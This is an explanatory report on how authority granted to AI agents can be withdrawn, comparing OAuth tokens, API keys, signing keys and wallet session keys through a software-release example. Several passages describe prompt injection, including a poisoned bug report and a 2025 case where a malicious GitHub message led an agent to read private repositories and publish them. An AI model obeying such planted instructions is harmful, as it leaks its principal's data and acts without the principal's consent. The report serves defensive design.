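# Revocable and irrevocable authority for AI agents

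## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority that can be taken back?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions on other systems in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that only writes replies is not an agent in this sense. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents by their ability to act on outside services, with the model deciding how while it is running. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that these systems act with limited human supervision.

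An agent's principal is the person or organisation that grants its authority and for whom it acts. (Writers on computer security often use the word more widely, for any party that can hold rights, including the agent.) An agent starts with no access to its principal's calendar, code or bank account. It gets access through a credential, which is data that a service accepts as proof of authority, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token that stands for a limited set of rights. Some credentials are much easier to take back than others.

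*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the exchange that many agent tools now rely on. Suppose an agent needs to read its principal's calendar. It asks for access, and the principal approves. An authorization server then issues the agent an access token, a string of characters with a particular scope and lifetime. The agent sends this token with its request to the resource server, which holds the calendar. The resource server checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

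That last check turns a request into an authorised act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates authentication, which confirms who is asking, from authorization, which determines what that party may do. A service can get both right and still do something the principal never agreed to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail, so the mail service could validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

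A principal can revoke an agent's authority without disrupting its own access only if the agent holds a separate grant. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, illustrate this with a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who gives a friend the code can later shut the friend out only by changing it, which also ends the member's own access under the old code. The club also can't tell which of the two came in on a given night. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, and reserve "delegation" for a grant that the giver can revoke separately and whose use others can trace to the recipient. Under this distinction, an agent that logs in with its principal's password is impersonating the principal.

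### A software release as an example

Suppose a company makes software that other firms build into their own products. A customer reports a bug, and the company asks an AI agent to fix it, test the fix, sign a new release, publish it and email the customers. The agent needs separate authority for each step.

| Step | Authority the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Fix the bug | Read the bug report and the code; write to one branch, a working copy kept apart from the main code |
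| Test the fix | Start jobs on the company's test machines and read the results |
| Sign the release | Obtain a signature made with the company's private key, by which customers' software recognises a genuine release |
| Publish it | Add a new version of one package to a public registry |
| Email customers | Read the list of addresses; send mail from the company's account |

Some AI agents can already repair software and publish the fix. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asked five models to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, test each fix and publish it to a repository set up for the experiment. While their approval remained in place, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each published an authorised fix in all four runs. Gemma 4 31B did so in one of four, and the small Qwen2.5-7B in none.

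A single credential covering all five steps would be convenient but much too broad. Zhou and Zhang write that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, permission to read the customer list does not include permission to send it anywhere. Grants can be quite narrow in practice. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, a company can authorise a single automated workflow to publish a package. Each publication then uses a short-lived token tied to that workflow, instead of a long-lived write token that might leak through a log file.

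Even so, nobody can be sure in advance that the list is complete. The agent decides how to do the task, and it may discover halfway through testing that the fault is in another team's code, which it cannot access. Booth and colleagues leave open how to limit an agent to the least authority it needs when its principal cannot fully predict what it will have to do. Granting more authority at the start reduces interruptions, but it also leaves more to withdraw if something goes wrong.

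### Revoking, expiring, cancelling and undoing

If something goes wrong and the company wants to stop the agent, "stop" could mean at least four things. Revocation ends a grant before it expires. Expiry ends a grant, or a token issued under it, at a preset time. Cancellation is a request to stop a running task. Undoing an effect restores things to how they were before the agent acted. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others, though it is easy to assume it does.

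The company might revoke the grant after the agent has sent the registry its request to publish and the connection has timed out. Zhou and Zhang work through a similar case involving a purchase. The revocation blocks a second attempt, but someone still has to ask the service whether it completed the first. Revoking the agent's credential does not by itself cancel a request the agent has already submitted or reverse its result.

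Expiry can also mislead, because an agent may keep its authority after its access token expires. Testing may take all afternoon, while the agent's access token lasts an hour. After that, the resource server refuses the token. But under OAuth the agent may also hold a refresh token, a credential used to obtain new access tokens. If so, it can carry on a moment later, because the grant is still in force. An access token can also outlast the grant. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) warns that some authorization servers can revoke a refresh token but not the access tokens already issued alongside it. If the company withdraws the grant on such a server, the last access token keeps working until it expires.

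Now suppose the company cancels the task while the emails are going out. Under *Tasks*, part of the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, the server acknowledges the cancellation request but has no obligation to stop the work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found a similar gap in agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. A tool's action could still take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Cancellation also doesn't revoke credentials, so an agent whose task has stopped still holds its token, as does any other program it gave a copy to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that an acknowledged cancellation does not establish whether other work the task started, or messages it has already handed to other services, can still take effect.

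Finally, undoing the effect of an agent's action does not revoke the agent's authority. If the company finds that the new release is faulty and removes it from the registry, the agent still has the right to publish. If the agent is still working on the task, it may well upload another version minutes later.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that when an account holder withdraws an agent's authority, the withdrawal should invalidate active credentials and stop pending execution. A system can do either without the other. Both differ from corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without obstructing it. Revocation does not require that disposition, because the service refuses the agent's request.

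A revocation or cancellation can prevent an effect only if the system concerned acts on it before the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold the effect. In Khan's account, the commit point for an email is the handover for delivery, and for a payment it is the request that captures the money.

Designers have some control over where the commit point falls. For example, npm lets developers stage a package by uploading it to await approval before release. GitHub announced in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that maintainers can approve a staged package only after a malware scan has finished. If an agent is allowed only to stage the release and a person must approve it, the upload commits the company to very little. The approval becomes the commit point, and the company can cancel the release until then.

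### Two senses of "irrevocable"

People sometimes call authority irrevocable because the principal cannot withdraw the grant, and sometimes because nobody can reverse what the agent did with it. Calling the grant irrevocable and the effect irreversible distinguishes the two. A single software release can involve every combination of revocable or irrevocable grants and reversible or irreversible effects.

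| | Reversible effect | Irreversible effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Revocable grant** | Write access to a working branch, which the code repository checks at every change. The company can remove the access and restore the old code. | Permission to send email, which the mail server checks at every message. The company can withdraw it after the first message but cannot recall that message. |
| **Irrevocable grant** | A one-hour token for editing draft release notes, which the document service accepts without consulting the issuer. The company has to wait out the hour, then restores the earlier draft. | A single-use permit to publish one version, which the registry honours until it expires, even if the company has withdrawn its approval. Once the registry uses the permit, the version is public. |

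The irrevocable grants in the lower row are used in real designs for ordinary engineering reasons. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe self-contained tokens, which carry all the information a resource server needs to decide. The server doesn't have to query the authorization server at every request, but it also isn't notified of a revocation unless the two have another channel between them. The single-use permit resembles the reservation in Santos-Grueiro's system, where one service approves an exact effect, another carries it out, and the reservation passes the approval between them. The reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn, but only until a set expiry time. An irrevocable grant can therefore be temporary, with the company unable to withdraw it for an hour or a few seconds.

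Misplaced confidence seems most likely in the upper right cell. The company can switch off the agent's mail access as soon as it notices a problem, but it can't take back messages the agent has already sent. A better switch would reduce the number of those messages, but it wouldn't help customers who have already read one.

Reversibility also comes in degrees and can depend on detailed conditions. Under npm's unpublish policy, the owner of a newly created package can remove it within 72 hours, as long as no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner. A popular package will soon fail these conditions. Even a successful removal does not restore the earlier state. The removal can't be undone, npm never allows the same version number to be used again, and anyone who downloaded the package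 still has a copy.

In such cases, the company can only compensate, which means taking a later action that offsets an effect without restoring what was there before. It can mark the faulty version as deprecated, so that npm warns everyone who downloads it, and it can send its customers a correction. Both are worth doing, but a customer who installed the faulty release on Monday and reads the correction on Wednesday has already had the faulty version for two days.

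### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Organisations have been taking back access from employees, contractors and ordinary programs for decades. Agents make this harder, partly because they act fast. Bucci and colleagues observe that existing safeguards are designed for human error at human speed, while agents make different kinds of mistakes, more quickly and on a larger scale. Agents also run for a long time. South notes that a task may outlast the access token it began with, so the agent needs some way to renew its authority, and the principal may have stopped watching by then.

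Agents pass work to other agents, and Zhu and Wang point out that revoking one token can leave a separately delegated credential able to act. Text can also mislead agents. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them as though they came from its principal. In the release example, the agent reads a bug report from outside the company while holding the right to publish.

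## How do bearer credentials, signing keys and scoped tokens differ?

The company in the release example could give its agent authority by pasting a long-lived npm token into a settings file, handing over the private key that signs its releases, or having an authorization server issue a token that covers one package for one hour. The agent could do its work with any of these, but they differ in what happens when the company wants to take back the authority or a stranger gets a copy.

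The usual names for credentials overlap because they describe different properties. "Bearer" means that anyone with a copy can use the credential, "scoped" means that it covers only certain operations, and "revocable" means that it can be withdrawn early. An OAuth access token is often all three, with the authorization server able to withdraw it. The holder of a signing key, by contrast, never shows it to anyone and instead uses it to produce signatures that others can check.

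### Bearer credentials

*RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is the internet standard for using bearer tokens with OAuth. It defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If a thief sends an agent's token, the resource server cannot tell from the token alone that the sender is not the agent.

An API key is a simpler bearer credential, a long random string that a service issues for a customer's programs to use. Many keys have no expiry date and cover everything the account can do. They are common in agent tools. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by the security firm Astrix, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

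Suppose the company puts an API key for its mail service in a file that the agent can read. When the agent opens the file, the key becomes part of the text the model is working from. A test script prints the key to a log, and the version control system stores the file in its history. When the work is finished, an engineer deletes the file, but this doesn't revoke the key. The mail service checks each incoming key against its own record of valid keys, so every surviving copy still works. To revoke the key, someone has to get the mail service to change that record.

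Changing the record of a key stops every copy from working, so a nightly billing program that uses the same key fails too. This seems to be one reason owners leave leaked keys working for years.

The best-known figure on such keys comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and replacing leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and 64% in January 2026. This small drop suggests that owners who don't act soon after a leak seldom act later. GitGuardian reports that the share still valid is higher for newer leaks, at 66% for credentials found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

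GitGuardian benefits if the problem looks large, and its figure covers only credentials that it can test automatically. It points out that a working credential isn't necessarily dangerous, since some give access to very little. Still, these keys were public, and nobody asked their issuers to disable them, though the issuers could presumably have disabled most of them at any time.

The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), written from GitGuardian's perspective, attributes the delay to security engineers being able to see that a key works but usually not which services will fail without it. The article recommends issuing a replacement, moving every program over to it, watching for faults, and only then revoking the original. That order protects the business, but it leaves the leaked key working until the last step. If a company gives an agent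 a key that no other program uses, it can revoke the key first and investigate afterwards.

Even if someone deletes a key promptly, the deletion may take time to work. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Aikido. In each of ten trials, the testers created a Google API key, deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median about 16. The deletion spread gradually across Google's servers, so success rates varied widely. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An agent sending five requests a second could make about 4,800 attempts during the median delay.

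Google told users on screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Leon also found that deletion took effect in about 5 seconds for a key to a Google service account, an identity meant for programs, and in about a minute for a newer type of Gemini key. Long delays are therefore avoidable, even in a very large service. Google closed Aikido's report without a fix, then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug.

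### Binding a token to a key

An issuer can make a stolen token much less useful by tying it to a private key that the thief doesn't have. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, specify one way to do this with OAuth, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). It works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key.
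2. The authorization server issues a token and associates it with that public key.
3. For every request, the agent's software signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. (A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data, which changes unpredictably if the data changes at all.)
4. The resource server checks the signature and confirms that the proof and the token go with the same key. If they don't, it refuses the request.

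Someone who finds a DPoP token in a log can't produce the proof needed to use it. *RFC 8705* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) gets a similar result from mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection identify themselves with certificates. The authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the resource server rejects the token if it arrives over a connection with a different one. The resource server has to ask for the certificate before it sees the token, so its operator must decide in advance which connections need one. DPoP avoids this and also suits programs that run in a browser, where client certificates are awkward to use.

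Binding guards against theft more than misuse. Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP's security no longer holds if an attacker can run code inside the client. Even if the attacker can't copy the key, they can have the client sign any proofs they need. A prompt injection can succeed without running the attacker's code in the client. If a poisoned bug report leads the agent to send an email, the agent's software will sign the proof as usual. DPoP's proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it wouldn't stop the mail service from delivering Alice's summary to Bob.

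An attacker who controls the client can also sign proofs with future timestamps and save them for later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose. Otherwise, the saved proofs can work until the token expires.

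Binding also gives the company a second way to end the agent's access. Each request needs a fresh signature, so if the company controls the only copy of the private key, it can destroy the key to make the token unusable. This works even if the resource server never receives notice that the token was revoked, although the agent could still use proofs signed before the key was destroyed.

### Scoped tokens

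A scope is a label that an authorization server attaches to a token to show what the token permits, such as reading a customer list. Jones and Hardt leave the meaning of these labels to each authorization server. If a request goes beyond the token's scope, the resource server refuses it. Jones and Hardt also recommend specifying in each token which service it is intended for, so that a dishonest service can't reuse it elsewhere, and having bearer tokens expire within an hour.

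Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, set out a stricter version for a gateway that stands between agents and an application. They write the rule in terms of sets. If Scopes(*a*) is the set of scopes that the application has granted to an agent's account *a*, and ReqScopes(*t*) is the set that a tool *t* requires, then the agent can see the tool only if:

ReqScopes(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*) and PolicyAllows(*a*, *t*)

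The first condition is that the agent has every scope the tool needs. A newsletter tool might require permission to read the customer list and to send mail, so an agent with only the mail permission wouldn't find the tool on its list. The second condition covers rules that scopes can't express well, such as hiding certain fields. The gateway builds the list from the agent's current permissions, so withdrawing a scope also removes the tools that depend on it.

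Zhu and colleagues require that revoking a key take effect immediately at every entry point to the application. A single gateway that checks each request against its own records can realistically meet this requirement, but Leon's results show how far a service with many servers can fall short.

A narrow scope is useful mainly because it limits the damage done before anyone notices a problem. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious message in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish what it found. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. A token for the public repository alone would not have given it access to the others. A narrow scope does not prevent misuse within its limits, so an agent allowed to publish only one package can still publish a harmful version of it.

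### How a signature outlives its key

To sign a release, the company's software computes a hash of the release file and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The company publishes the signature with the file. A customer's installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and uses the company's public key to check that the signature matches.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows what the check involves. Let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, and let the private key be 7. Suppose that the hash of the release is 4. The company raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The customer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is good:

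4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and 16³ mod 33 = 4

If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the numbers would not have matched. Real RSA keys usually replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from it. Real software also pads the hash in a set way before signing it.

A customer can verify a signed file with only the file, the signature and the public key. The calculation doesn't depend on the date or on whether the company still trusts the key, and it works offline, so it will give the same result in ten years. A mail service can refuse an API key because the key works only there. But thousands of customers' computers check signatures independently, so revoking a signing key means reaching all of them.

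Certificates are the usual way to tell verifiers that a signing key should no longer be trusted. A certificate authority is an organisation that signs certificates, which state who a public key belongs to and between which dates. If a key's owner reports it stolen, the authority adds the certificate's serial number to a certificate revocation list, a signed list that verifiers can download. Verifiers can also ask about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Both methods depend on the verifier checking, and much software accepts the certificate if it can't get an answer.

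The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, admits that revocation "doesn't work very well" and is responding by letting certificates expire sooner. It offers certificates that last six days and carry no address for checking revocation. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, but industry rules will cap the lifetime at 47 days from March 15, 2029.

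Short lifetimes suit website certificates, which are checked only when someone connects. But a software release signed on Monday must still install next year, long after a six-day certificate has expired. The installer therefore has to verify when the company signed the release, and it can't rely on the signer's own timestamp. A thief who steals the key on Wednesday can set a computer's clock back to Monday and sign a fake release that appears to predate the theft.

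A trusted timestamp deals with this backdating problem. Under *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the company sends a hash of its signature to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together with its own key, so the thief can't get Monday's timestamp on Wednesday. The authority never sees the release and doesn't vouch for its contents. Debian's *tsa-policy.md*, a timestamping policy from the open-source signing project Sigstore, requires the timestamp to fall within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation. A signature that passes remains valid after the company revokes the certificate.

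The thief could still have signed and timestamped something in the hours before the company noticed. To invalidate that signature, the certificate authority has to backdate the revocation to the theft, which also invalidates any genuine release signed in those hours. According to a 2021 post on OpenSSL's mailing list, checking an old signature also requires revocation data from when the certificate was valid, because authorities don't have to keep expired certificates on their revocation lists.

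#### Two revocations at OpenAI

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. On March 31, an automated workflow that signed OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The workflow had access to the signing certificate. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attacker probably didn't obtain the certificate, but the company treated it as compromised.

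OpenAI delayed revoking the certificate because immediate revocation could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine applications already signed with it. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check of a developer's software before release, and macOS by default blocks downloaded applications that lack it. A thief could still have used the key to sign a fake ChatGPT application, but a user would have had to override the Mac's warning to run it. OpenAI set the full revocation for May 8, four weeks after its announcement, to give customers time to update.

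Five days after that date, OpenAI reported another case in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Malware on two employees' devices had reached code repositories containing signing certificates for its products. OpenAI again stopped new notarizations first and scheduled full revocation for June 12, about a month later. It found no misuse of the certificates in either case.

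OpenAI could wait because Apple had a separate way to block new software. A company whose customers check only the signature would have had to either break its genuine releases or leave a possibly stolen key valid. An agent that holds a release key exposes its principal to the same choice, and strangers could try to manipulate the agent through the bug reports it reads.

### Wallet keys and smart accounts

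A certificate has an authority that can revoke it, but a plain blockchain wallet key does not. On Ethereum, a public ledger that records payments and runs programs, the address of an ordinary account is computed from its public key. The network's computers accept a transaction if the signature is valid, the transaction is next in sequence and the account can pay for it. No bank or issuer keeps a list of stolen keys, and the owner can't change the key of an ordinary account.

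If an agent has a copy of a plain wallet key, the owner's only real remedy is to move the assets to a new account before someone else does. The old key still controls the old address, so any later payment to that address is also at risk. Giving an agent the key therefore grants it irrevocable authority over the whole account, and the payments the agent makes are generally irreversible as well.

A smart account changes this by putting a program in control of the money. Under ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for such accounts, a request to spend goes through a shared contract, which calls the account's code to decide whether to accept the signature. The owner can therefore write rules that a plain account can't have. One common rule allows a session key, a second key with limited powers that the owner can give to an agent. The account might accept that key only for payments to one cloud provider,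 up to $50 a day, until Friday.

The owner revokes the session key by sending a transaction that removes it from the account's records. Once the network has processed that transaction, every copy of the key is useless, including copies the owner doesn't know about. If the agent submits a payment at about the same time, the network may still process the payment first. Until the network processes the revocation, the daily cap limits what the owner can lose, provided the account's code has no mistakes.

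An account can also require several signers, such as two out of three. An agent that holds one of the three keys can then propose payments but can't make any alone. The holders of the other two keys can replace the agent's key if it leaks.

Since May 2025, a change to Ethereum called EIP-7702 has let an ordinary account use the code of a smart account while keeping its address. The owner can then issue session keys and set caps. But the original key keeps full control of the account, so these rules restrict only the session keys. They don't protect an owner who has already given the original key to an agent.

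### Keeping the key away from the agent

The agent in the release example needs a signature but doesn't need to hold the key. The company can keep the key with a signing service on another machine or in a hardware security module, a device that signs data but doesn't release its keys. The agent then has only permission to ask for signatures, and the company can revoke that permission. The company can also be fairly sure that no copies of the key exist. The same arrangement works for a wallet key.

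Hardware alone isn't enough, because a device that signs every request is almost as useful to an attacker as the key. Something has to decide which requests deserve a signature. Ganesan's proposal, published in November 2026, gives this job to a separate program called the Agent Authenticator. It borrows from passkeys, the credentials that let people log in with a fingerprint or PIN while a private key stays on their phone or laptop. Applied to publishing a release, the design would work roughly like this:

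1. A named employee uses a passkey to sign a mandate. This lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires.
2. The agent asks to publish a version. The authenticator, which runs outside the agent's control, compares the request with the mandate. The software that runs the agent supplies the registry's address from the live connection, so text that misleads the model can't redirect the signature to another site.
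3. The mandate lists publishing as an action that needs approval, so the authenticator sends a summary to the employee's phone. The employee's approval covers that one action and can't serve for another.
4. The authenticator signs with a key that works only for this agent at this registry. The registry checks the signature, mandate and approval, then issues a short-lived token bound to the same key.

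The agent's credential ends when the mandate expires, an administrator revokes it, or the agent's computer fails a later security check. If the company revokes the agent's access at its central login service, the authenticator destroys the corresponding keys. The employee's own access continues because the registry records the agent's credential separately. Each signature includes a counter that must go up, so if two copies of a key were in use, the registry would receive a number out of order and revoke the credential.

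Ganesan has not built the system, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan argues that the design would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole npm tokens and used them to publish infected packages. That seems plausible, since stolen tokens would not work from another machine and a person would have to approve each publication. But most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights could bypass the authenticator's own check. Ganesan also concedes that people may tire of approval requests and stop reading them, and a signing service can't do much about a harmful release that an employee has approved.

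### The three compared

The table describes the common form of each credential. It uses an API key as the example of a bearer credential, though a scoped token may also be one.

| | Long-lived API key | Signing key | Scoped OAuth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Every copy works for whoever has it. | Every copy can produce valid signatures. Hardware can prevent copying. | Every copy works, unless the issuer has bound the token to a key. |
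| **Scope** | Often everything the account can do. | Whatever verifiers accept from that key. A smart account can restrict a session key. | Named operations at a named service, usually for a short time. |
| **Who can end the grant** | The service that issued it. | The certificate authority, for verifiers that check. The account's owner, for a session key. Nobody, for a plain wallet key. | The authorization server. |
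| **How soon** | From about 5 seconds to 23 minutes in Leon's tests of Google credentials. | When each verifier next gets revocation data, which may be never. For a session key, when the network processes the removal. | At the next check with the authorization server, or else at expiry. |
| **What survives** | Anything the holder has already read, changed or sent. | Signatures already made, often still valid, and completed payments. | Completed actions, and sometimes other tokens from the same grant. |

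For the software release, the company should use scoped tokens for reading the bug report, writing to the branch and running the tests. Binding each token to a key would limit the harm if the token turned up in a test log. The agent should request the release signature from a signing service and never hold the signing key. It can publish with npm's short-lived workflow token. For the customer email, a token that can send only from one address to one mailing list is safer than the mail service's general API key. If the service offers only API keys, the agent should at least have its own.

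Suppose the company then discovers that the bug report contained a prompt injection. It revokes the agent's tokens and its permission to request signatures. It doesn't have to revoke the signing certificate, so its customers' existing software is unaffected. The company can use the signing service's log to find and examine every file signed since the agent opened the report. If the agent had held the key itself, the company would have no such list and would have to prepare every customer for a new certificate.

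## How fast can OAuth withdraw an agent's access?

In the release example, the company revokes its agent's OAuth tokens as soon as it discovers the prompt injection. How soon the agent loses access depends mostly on how each service checks those tokens. One service might refuse the agent's next request, while another keeps accepting the same token for an hour.

### From consent to the first request

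Suppose the agent needs the customer list, which the company keeps behind an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, in the version of July 28, 2026, sets out the OAuth exchange roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document that identifies its authorization server.
2. The software generates a random secret and opens a browser page at the authorization server, passing along a hash of the secret. An employee logs in there and approves the access.
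3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code.
4. The software sends the code and the secret to the authorization server. The secret matches the hash, which shows that the program collecting the tokens is the one that started the exchange.
5. The authorization server returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
6. The software attaches the access token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

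The employee only has to give the approval. After that, the software can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens without anyone's involvement.

Access tokens are harder to revoke than refresh tokens because the software sends the two to different servers. It sends the refresh token back to the authorization server, which can check its own records and refuse it. It sends the access token to the MCP server, which may accept it without contacting the authorization server.

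### What a revocation request does

RFC 7009, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, specifies the standard method. To revoke a token, a program sends it to the authorization server. The server confirms the program's identity, checks that the token was issued to that program, invalidates the token and returns a success code. It returns the same code if the token was already invalid. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists.

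Servers must support revocation for refresh tokens but only "should" support it for access tokens, which in internet standards means they can leave it out for a good reason. A server that supports both should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token. If the company revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token in place, and the agent can use it to get another access token. The company therefore needs to revoke the refresh token or the whole grant to stop the agent.

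Even that may miss tokens the agent obtained by exchanging its own. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of how language agents keep track of withdrawn permissions, notes that OAuth's token exchange standard doesn't require a lasting link between the original token and the new one.

RFC 7009 also has the agent's own software send the revocation request. That suits an application that revokes its tokens when its user logs out, but it is a poor way to stop an agent that an attacker may be controlling. RFC 7009 acknowledges that it is not generally meant to counter token theft and abuse. It allows the principal to revoke a grant by other means, and the authorization server to invalidate tokens in response to a threat. The company would probably use the authorization server's administration page, but RFC 7009 doesn't specify how that page should work.

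### Self-contained and reference tokens

A self-contained access token carries its own permissions and expiry date, so a resource server can check it without asking the issuer. It is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), which the issuer signs. The signature stays valid after the token is revoked, so a server that doesn't check with the issuer will keep accepting the token until it expires.

A reference token is a string that only its issuer, the authorization server, can interpret. The resource server has to send the token to the authorization server to find out what it permits, so the authorization server can revoke the token by changing its own record.

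Many large services use self-contained tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a "revocation gap" in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which arises because resource servers by default check a token's signature, lifetime and permissions locally, without contacting Entra ID again. According to Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, access tokens for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store and build code, lasted up to an hour. A user could therefore keep access until the token expired, even after an administrator had disabled the account.

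Shortening a token's lifetime is the simplest remedy. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes a web interface to supercomputers whose developers check tokens locally to avoid the delay and network traffic of a lookup. They accepted that they couldn't revoke an issued token or update the user's permissions in it, and relied on very short lifetimes to limit the harm. When a token expires, the client must return to the authorization server, which can refuse to issue a new one.

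### Looking up a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the usual way for a resource server to look up a token. The resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. The reply can include an active token's scope and expiry time, but it should give no further details about an inactive token, including why it is inactive.

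The method also works for self-contained tokens if the authorization server can interpret them and keeps a record of revocations. A service's operator could therefore choose to check the same kind of token locally when the agent reads a file, but look it up with the authorization server when the agent sends an email.

To save time, a resource server can keep a reply and reuse it for a short period, such as 30 seconds. If the company revokes the token during that period, the server will still accept the token until it discards the reply. Richer forbids keeping a reply past the token's own expiry and suggests that highly sensitive systems not keep replies at all.

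### Publishing a list

The issuer can publish the status of all its tokens together instead of answering a query about each one. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives every token a numbered position in a list of bits. In the simplest version, 0 means the token is valid and 1 means it isn't. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the list. A resource server downloads it and checks the position given in the token.

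A list of a million tokens, with one bit for each, takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. One download covers many agents, so the resource server contacts the issuer far less often than if it looked up each token individually. The resource server also doesn't reveal which token it is checking.

However, the list may be out of date. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every 15 minutes, and the company revokes a token at 12:01. At 12:10, the resource server downloads the noon list, which still shows the token as valid. Looker and colleagues recommend that servers normally keep a list for a set time after downloading it, which spreads out the load. If that time is 15 minutes, the server will accept the revoked token until 12:25. For critical uses, the server can instead count the 15 minutes from when the issuer made the list, and check again at 12:15.

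Token status lists are close to becoming a formal internet standard. In late November 2026, version 21 of the draft was with the RFC Editor, whose staff prepare approved standards for publication.

### Sending out events

An issuer can also notify services when something changes, using the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices between systems. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which include a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in a user's risk level. Its definition of a user covers "robotic" users as well as people, so a company could use these events for agents. A service that receives a session-revoked event can end the agent's access without waiting for its token to expire.

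The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025. *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) reports that implementers first tested their products against the final versions that October. A companion profile, meant to help different companies' products work together, is taking longer. According to *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (OpenID Foundation, 2026), the working group decided on September 15, 2026 to revise it after public comments and restart the review.

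Microsoft has used such events for several years, first in its email, chat and document-sharing services. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives near real time as the goal but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to take effect. The method also works for some programs that have their own accounts, as many agents do. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled or deleted program account can lose access to Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data, within minutes instead of 60 to 90 minutes. The program has to declare support for this feature, which also has licensing limits.

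In exchange, Microsoft lets these tokens last much longer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives a maximum of 28 hours and cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. Microsoft reasons that events now control revocation, rather than an arbitrary period. That is reasonable if the events arrive, but if one doesn't, an agent might keep its access for more than a day, whereas an ordinary token would have expired within 90 minutes. Adding events to short-lived tokens seems safer than using events to justify long-lived ones.

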